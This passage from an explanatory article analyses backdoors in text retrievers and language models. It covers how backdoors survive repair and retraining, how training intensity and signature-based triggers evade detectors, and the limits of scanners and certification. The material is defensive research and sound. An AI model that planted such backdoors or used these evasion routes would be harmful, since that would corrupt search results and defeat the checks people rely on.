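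The researchers then retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained high attack success after as few as 50, while OrthoPurify's rose much more slowly. The comparison covers only two attacks on one model. CLP had left attack success above 50% on both, so retraining had little to restore. Attackers had originally needed only about 300 poisoned examples to plant these backdoors, so at 500 the test must partly measure how fast a model learns a new backdoor. OrthoPurify resisted retraining longer than Fine-Pruning, but the comparison included no clean model, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify resists as long as a model that was never backdoored.

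Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who keeps the planted update close to the directions of clean training. OrthoPurify still removed the backdoor after they lowered the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees. They recommend using the lowest threshold that preserves answer quality, since a defender wouldn't know about such an attack.

### Who would retrain a repaired model?

An outsider can rarely change the weights of a model that someone else has repaired and runs privately. Min and colleagues acknowledge this about their retraining test, and it is a reasonable objection to treating every recoverable backdoor as a practical danger.

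An attacker may not have to change the weights to recover the backdoor. Min and colleagues found that altered inputs raised attack success on repaired networks by an average of 66 points but barely affected clean networks. This is stronger evidence than Zhu, Liang and Wu's similar test, in which clean networks were often fooled too.

The other reply is that users do the retraining themselves. Zhu, Wei and colleagues assume that an organisation downloads a model, repairs it and then fine-tunes it for its own task. Its data would normally contain no poisoned examples, unlike the data in the retraining tests. But the backdoor in Jin and colleagues' encoders rebounded after training on clean data alone, so clean data can be enough, at least for a backdoor designed to appear through fine-tuning. Contaminated data is also a greater risk for a model with a suppressed backdoor than for a clean one.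 Long and colleagues altered 20% of a retriever's training examples to plant their backdoor, whereas Min and colleagues needed 1% or less to revive one in image classifiers. If text retrievers behave similarly, a few poisoned examples in a public dataset could undo a repair.

### A recovery test for retrievers

Nobody has yet had a repair that disables a backdoor in a text retriever, which is needed to test whether the backdoor can be recovered afterward. The repairs that Xu and colleagues tried, including inject-and-remove, left the original backdoor working.

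Once a repair works, its developers should check document scores as well as rankings. In the "Middlemarch" example, the trigger raised the cathedral guide's score from 0.31 to 0.74, which put it above the biography. Suppose a repair changes the triggered scores to 0.66 for the guide and 0.70 for the biography. The biography is first again, and the attack success rate is zero for a system that returns one document. But the trigger still adds 0.35 to the guide's score, about four-fifths of its original effect, and a small change in the weights could rank the guide first again.

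The retraining test would require three retrievers: the repaired one, a clean one, and one repaired with knowledge of the real trigger. Researchers would train all three on the same question–passage pairs, adding a few triggered questions matched with the wrong passages, and rebuild the index each time. A second run with only clean pairs would show what happens when an ordinary user adapts the model.

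The main result would be the number of triggered pairs needed to restore, say, half of the original harm. For a backdoor that promotes one document, harm is the share of triggered searches that rank that document first. For one that suppresses evidence, harm is measured by the drop in how often the right passage appears in the top results and by the gap in F1 between plain and triggered questions. If ten pairs produce a gap of 15 points in the repaired retriever but only 2 points in the clean one, the repair has only suppressed the backdoor. If both retrievers need several hundred pairs, the repair has probably removed it.

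OrthoPurify would be a good candidate for such a test, because many published retrievers are fine-tuned versions of a public encoder whose original weights are available. It reduced attack success from 97% to 7% when the backdoor was in a vision-language model's image encoder. But a retriever trained from scratch has no public starting weights to subtract. Even when those weights exist, a user's 64 examples would have to resemble the publisher's training task. If the publisher adapted the retriever to Korean legal documents and the user tests it with English questions, the repair might remove legitimate learning as if it were a backdoor.

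## What it would take to certify a reused retriever as clean

Someone who certifies a downloaded retriever could be making any of three claims:

- a named scanner found nothing in this checkpoint
- the retriever's behaviour stays within a stated bound on a stated set of inputs
- the retriever has no backdoor

A clean scan shows only that the scanner found no backdoor, while direct testing can support a claim about how the retriever behaves on specified inputs. Nobody has a way to show from the weights alone that a trained text retriever has no backdoor, and researchers have proved that no efficient test can show this for some simpler networks. Records of a model's training and comparisons with other search methods can provide some of the missing evidence.

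### The evidence each claim needs

To support the claim that a scanner found nothing, a tester has to record which file was scanned, the scanner's version and the alarm threshold. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, identifies the file because changing even one weight changes the hash. The result no longer applies once someone fine-tunes or compresses the retriever. To judge how much to trust the result, a user also needs to know how often the scanner catches backdoored retrievers and how often it flags clean ones.

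A claim about a stated set of inputs is easiest to support when the tester can try them all. Suppose a tester has 100 questions with known supporting documents and a vocabulary of 30,000 words. Adding each word to each question takes three million searches, which is practical. If no word lowers the share of questions with the right document in the top 20 by more than ten points, the tester has established that limit only for those questions and words.

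This test would have had a good chance of exposing Xu and colleagues' "author" backdoor, because it tries every word instead of the eight that their detectors inserted. Among 30,000 words, some harmless ones would look bad by chance and others because they change a question's meaning, so the tester would have to repeat the worst cases on new questions. The method quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers, since pairs of words alone give 900 million combinations per question. It also doesn't cover triggers that consist of a grammar mistake.

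For larger sets, the tester can draw inputs at random. If n random queries produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 successful queries put it below 0.1%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 queries a day could still have 100 failures a day. The bound applies only to queries drawn in the same way, but an attacker can choose a query that contains the trigger. A benchmark score has the same weakness, and a few altered questions may barely change its average.

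Geometry gives a stronger bound for a single query. If all document embeddings have length 1 and one document scores g higher than another, the order of the two can't change as long as

‖u′ − u‖ < g / 2

where u and u′ are the query's embeddings before and after a change in wording. In the "Middlemarch" example, the biography leads the history of Coventry by 0.27, so a shift of less than 0.135 can't reverse them. The difficulty is proving that no possible rewording causes a larger shift, because many rewordings should.

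The claim that a retriever has no backdoor covers every input, including untested ones. It is also partly a claim about how the model was made, because clean models can contain trigger-like features that nobody planted. Supporting the claim would require either a proof about all possible inputs or a trustworthy account of every training step.

### What a passed scan is worth

*CLIP-Inspector* flagged all five backdoored models in Jin and colleagues' test. If a scanner's true detection rate is d, the chance of five detections in a row is d⁵, which equals 5% when d is 0.55. With 95% confidence, then, five out of five supports only a detection rate above 55%, and only for that kind of attack. A tester would need 29 detections in 29 trials to support a rate above 90%, and 299 in 299 for a rate above 99%. By the same reasoning, a scanner that flags none of ten clean models could still have a false-alarm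 rate as high as 26%, and a tester would need 59 clean models without an alarm to put the rate below 5%.

The risk that remains after a pass also depends on how common backdoors are. If p is the share of checkpoints with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the risk is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 checkpoints are backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It passes 10 backdoored checkpoints and 9,405 clean ones, so a checkpoint that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being backdoored. If an adaptive attack cuts detection to 20%, the scanner passes 80 backdoored checkpoints and the risk is 0.84%, only slightly below the 1% risk before the scan.

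| Detection rate | Risk after a pass if 1% are backdoored | Risk after a pass if 10% are backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 55% | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 0.84% | 8.6% |

The share of retrievers that are backdoored, p, is unknown, and it probably differs between a well-known laboratory's releases and anonymous uploads. When a retriever passes a scan, a low estimated probability that it is backdoored may therefore depend more on the assumed value of p than on the scan.

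Running several scanners can help. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls redundant defences a critical insight of the programme but acknowledges that detection and repair remain difficult. Two scanners that each miss 10% of backdoors would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. But if both search for a small patch, an attack that uses something else will evade both. False alarms also add up. If three independent scanners each flag 5% of clean models, together they would flag about 14%.

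### The same detector on differently planted backdoors

A detection rate measured on a benchmark may not hold for backdoors planted in another way. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors for text classifiers. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion. The third, a meta classifier, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones by simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. On 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI competition, half of them backdoored, all three did fairly well:

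| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught | Risk after a pass if 1% are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% | 0.20% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% | 0.38% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% | 0.31% |

The last column applies the formula above to the measured rates.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a text encoder similar in design to those in many retrievers. They varied only how intensively the model learned from the poisoned examples. Lighter and heavier training than usual both made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, so a pass from it there was no evidence that a model was clean.

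Light and heavy training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. After light training, the search can find the real trigger, but the model responds too weakly for the detector to recognise it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so similar triggers give the search no signal to follow. Heavy training also evades the meta classifier by moving the weights far from those of the models the classifier was trained on. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the user will run, although light training worked better against PICCOLO and heavy training against the other two.

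In some combinations, detection was already too low to fall much. PICCOLO caught almost none of the sentiment models even with ordinary training, though it scored 81% on the competition's models. The study covers only classification, with one encoder and two datasets. Yan and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they suggest training and calibrating detectors on backdoors planted at several intensities, which would be sensible for retriever scanners too.

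### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for generative language models that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour. It relies on three observations about backdoored models:

- They focus their attention on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output often becomes much less varied.
- They tend to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
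- They often respond to partial or misspelled versions of the trigger.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they cause these effects. It takes little compute because it needs no further training and doesn't compute gradients. The company tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports good detection with few false alarms.

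Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's weights, and it was tested only on language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models when the task was writing insecure code, where the output varies more. The scanner has no formal guarantee, and an attacker could train the model not to respond to inputs that almost match the trigger.

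*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This is a weak result for memorisation, but the test did not cover Microsoft's full scanner. Microsoft extracts training data by prompting with special tokens from the model's chat format, whereas these samples had no prompt. The trigger was also a way of talking rather than a fixed string.

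A retriever's encoder outputs a vector, not text, so the scanner's first step has nothing to extract. The attention test might still work on a retriever, because Wang and colleagues found a similar shift of attention towards the trigger in CLIP's text encoder. The test would need another source of candidate words, such as the vocabulary test described above.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

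For some kinds of network, better scanners can't solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about this limit, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

One result shows how to backdoor any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse). The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which can't be forged without the attacker's secret key. Without that key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, so trigger inversion would fail even for someone who can read the weights. That person might still notice the extra machinery that checks signatures and suspect a backdoor.

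The other result shows that even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one, because the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features. One version assumes, as some modern encryption does, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Another assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

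Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further gradient descent doesn't change it. A backdoor in such a network would survive clean fine-tuning. But fine-tuning wouldn't affect the network's ordinary behaviour either, so a user who tried to adapt it to new documents would notice that it wasn't changing.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theory to deep networks, with a guarantee that holds however much computing power the tester has. If ε is the statistical distance between honestly trained and backdoored models, every test satisfies

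detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

With ε = 0.01, a test that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. In the construction, ε shrinks towards zero as the first layer compresses its input more strongly.

Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, which seems close to what an attacker on a retriever would want, but the theorem doesn't cover text retrievers. It requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. A text retriever's first layer is a learned table of word vectors, and its attention layers aren't guaranteed to preserve distances, even roughly. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectability to language models, but only if honest publishers also scramble their models with a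 cryptographic technique called obfuscation, which real publishers don't do.

None of the proofs about inspectors who can read the weights covers a retriever such as E5 or Contriever. The result that applies to any classifier would probably extend to a model that outputs vectors, but it leaves open whether someone could spot the parts added to the network. Under these assumptions, no test can certify every possible network. A reliable test for ordinary text encoders may still exist, though no one has proved that it does.

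Bogdanov and colleagues' work also makes "no backdoor" harder to define. Every network of the kind they study contains pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, whether or not anyone planted them. Honest and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution of weights. The important difference is that the attacker knows one of these pairs and nobody else can find one. Examining the weights therefore cannot show whether the publisher knows such a pair.

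### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a user can remove a backdoor from a model whether or not the backdoor can be detected.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 = 77, then 25 − 60 = 65, then 77 + 65 = 42. The user never asks the program to add 17 and 25 directly. If errors are independent, all three answers are right 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer then makes an error very unlikely.

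For models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function, the researchers query the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolate to that input. They repeat this many times and take the median. An attacker who corrupted the model near one chosen input gains little, because the method queries the model at other inputs. The researchers prove similar results for polynomials and for some simple functions of yes-or-no variables, such as shallow decision trees.

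The user doesn't have to assume that the model is free of backdoors. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a small sample. The main assumption is that the task's correct answers have the right mathematical form. The procedure must also require fewer resources than training a new model, or the user would have no reason to use the suspect one.

Retrieval doesn't fit these conditions, because there is no known way to split a question about George Eliot into two random questions whose answers add up to the right document. Even if there were, precision would be a problem. The basic linear method requires the model's typical error to be 20n times smaller than the error allowed in the result, where n is the number of input dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is a factor of 15,360. An improved version needs much less precision but assumes that the noise in the correct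 labels is harmless.

Paraphrasing a question several times and taking a vote lacks this protection, though it may look like the same idea. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt everything near a chosen input, so all queries close to it give the wrong answer. Paraphrasing failed against DisarmRAG for much the same reason.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

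Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the easier task of deciding whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker changes the function's output on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
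4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − c · V · ε

or one half if that is larger. Here c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this kind can assign every possible combination of labels. Simple functions have a small V, so the defender usually wins if the backdoor affects few enough inputs. The winning strategy trains fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers. These samples rarely include an altered input, so if most of the fresh models disagree with the suspect on the input in question, the defender rejects it.

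A neural network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For an encoder with 100 million weights, the guarantee would therefore apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one in 100 million inputs. The "author" trigger is far too common for the guarantee to cover, and direct testing has a better chance of finding it.

Defence against backdoors is possible with realistic computing power whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the type of function from examples. Such a defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Christiano and colleagues found a fast defence for decision trees that checks only how deep in the tree an input ends up. No one has proved whether trained text encoders are more like decision trees or obfuscated circuits.

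This kind of theorem has to assume that the trigger is chosen at random, because if attackers could choose it, the defender would have no way to tell the original function from the altered one. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so even a positive theorem would not certify a retriever. But the researchers note that a defender who can see the training process may have enough information to find a trigger that obfuscation would otherwise hide, which is a reason to ask publishers for training records.

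### Evidence from outside the weights

Some methods don't depend on recognising a backdoor in the finished model:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoint | Who published this exact file | Whether the published model is clean | Almost nothing |
| Reproducible or logged training | The weights came from the stated data, code and random numbers | Whether the data is clean | Up to a full training run |
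| Training from a trusted base | No outsider changed the weights after the base model's release | Backdoors in the base or the new training data | Training data and computing time |
| Comparison with another retriever | How far the two agree on the queries tried | Other queries and backdoors that both share | A second index |
| Comparison with keyword search | Where learned ranking departs from word matching | Whether a given difference is harmful | A keyword index and review time |
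| Monitoring in use | Whether known warning signs appear in the logs | Rare triggers and future queries | Storage, staff and some loss of privacy |

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. It protects against a third party who republishes a reputable provider's encoder with a backdoor added. It doesn't prove that the model is clean, because a publisher can sign a backdoored model deliberately or after unknowingly training on contaminated data. Microsoft distinguishes backdoors in weights from malicious code in model files, which can run as soon as a user loads the model. Malware scanners can look for such code, but they don't test for behavior the model learned in training.

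Bogdanov and colleagues propose a proof of origin built into the model. Its trainer could reveal a secret input that no one else could have found, whose output is unusually close to that of another input. The proof uses the same mathematics as their backdoor and has the same restrictions, so it isn't available for text retrievers. It would also identify the trainer without showing what the trainer intended.

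If a publisher releases a retriever's training data, code and random numbers, a user can repeat the training and compare the weights. But this gives up most of the computation saved by downloading a model, and small numerical differences between machines can make an exact match difficult. If the publisher also saves the weights at the end of each training stage, an auditor can use less computation by repeating only some of the stages. For example, an auditor who repeats five of 100 stages, chosen at random, has a 97% chance of catching a publisher who tampered with half of them, but only a 5% chance if the publisher tampered with just one.

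A cryptographic proof that the publisher ran the agreed program could replace repeating the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The random numbers also need certification, because their attack on one-hidden-layer networks tampers only with these numbers. The user can supply them, or several independent servers can generate them together. This approach suits a company that rents out computing power better than one that also designs the training.

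An organisation can train the retriever itself, starting from an encoder it already trusts. This rules out backdoors added by people who upload fine-tuned variants, but a backdoor in the base encoder may survive the training, as BadPre's did in text encoders. The organisation also has to check its own training data, since Long and colleagues planted their backdoor through data alone.

A second retriever is useful only if it comes from a different publisher, base model and dataset, because two models fine-tuned from the same encoder could inherit the same backdoor. It also needs its own index, which takes about 65 gigabytes for 21 million passages with 768 four-byte numbers per embedding.

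Keyword search has no trained weights to hide a backdoor in, but it often disagrees with a clean dense retriever. In Karpukhin and colleagues' tests, at least 19% of questions had an answer in the dense retriever's results but not in the keyword results. An alarm for every disagreement would therefore be useless, and a better sign is disagreement concentrated on one word. Suppose the two methods normally share no results for 20% of queries, and 160 logged queries contain "author". About 32 of those should share no results, give or take five. If 80 do, someone should read those queries, though keyword search may just do poorly on questions about books.

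A system can also pass the results of both dense retrieval and keyword search to the language model. If a trigger pushes the right document out of the dense results, keyword search may still supply it. Combining the results doesn't remove a document that the backdoor promotes, and it gives the language model more text to process.

Reviewers who monitor a retriever by checking a sample of its queries can find common triggers fairly quickly. If 0.8% of queries are triggered, a random sample of 200 has an 80% chance of including at least one. Sampling would almost certainly miss a trigger that an attacker uses once a month. Monitoring also helps only after the system has begun returning bad results.

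But one confirmed case can reveal the trigger. If the trigger is a word, a reviewer can find it by deleting words from the query one at a time until the retriever returns the right documents. The organisation can then search its logs for other affected queries and train the retriever to return the right documents when the trigger is present. No one has reported this repair on a text retriever, but repairs made with the real trigger held up under retraining in Min and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.
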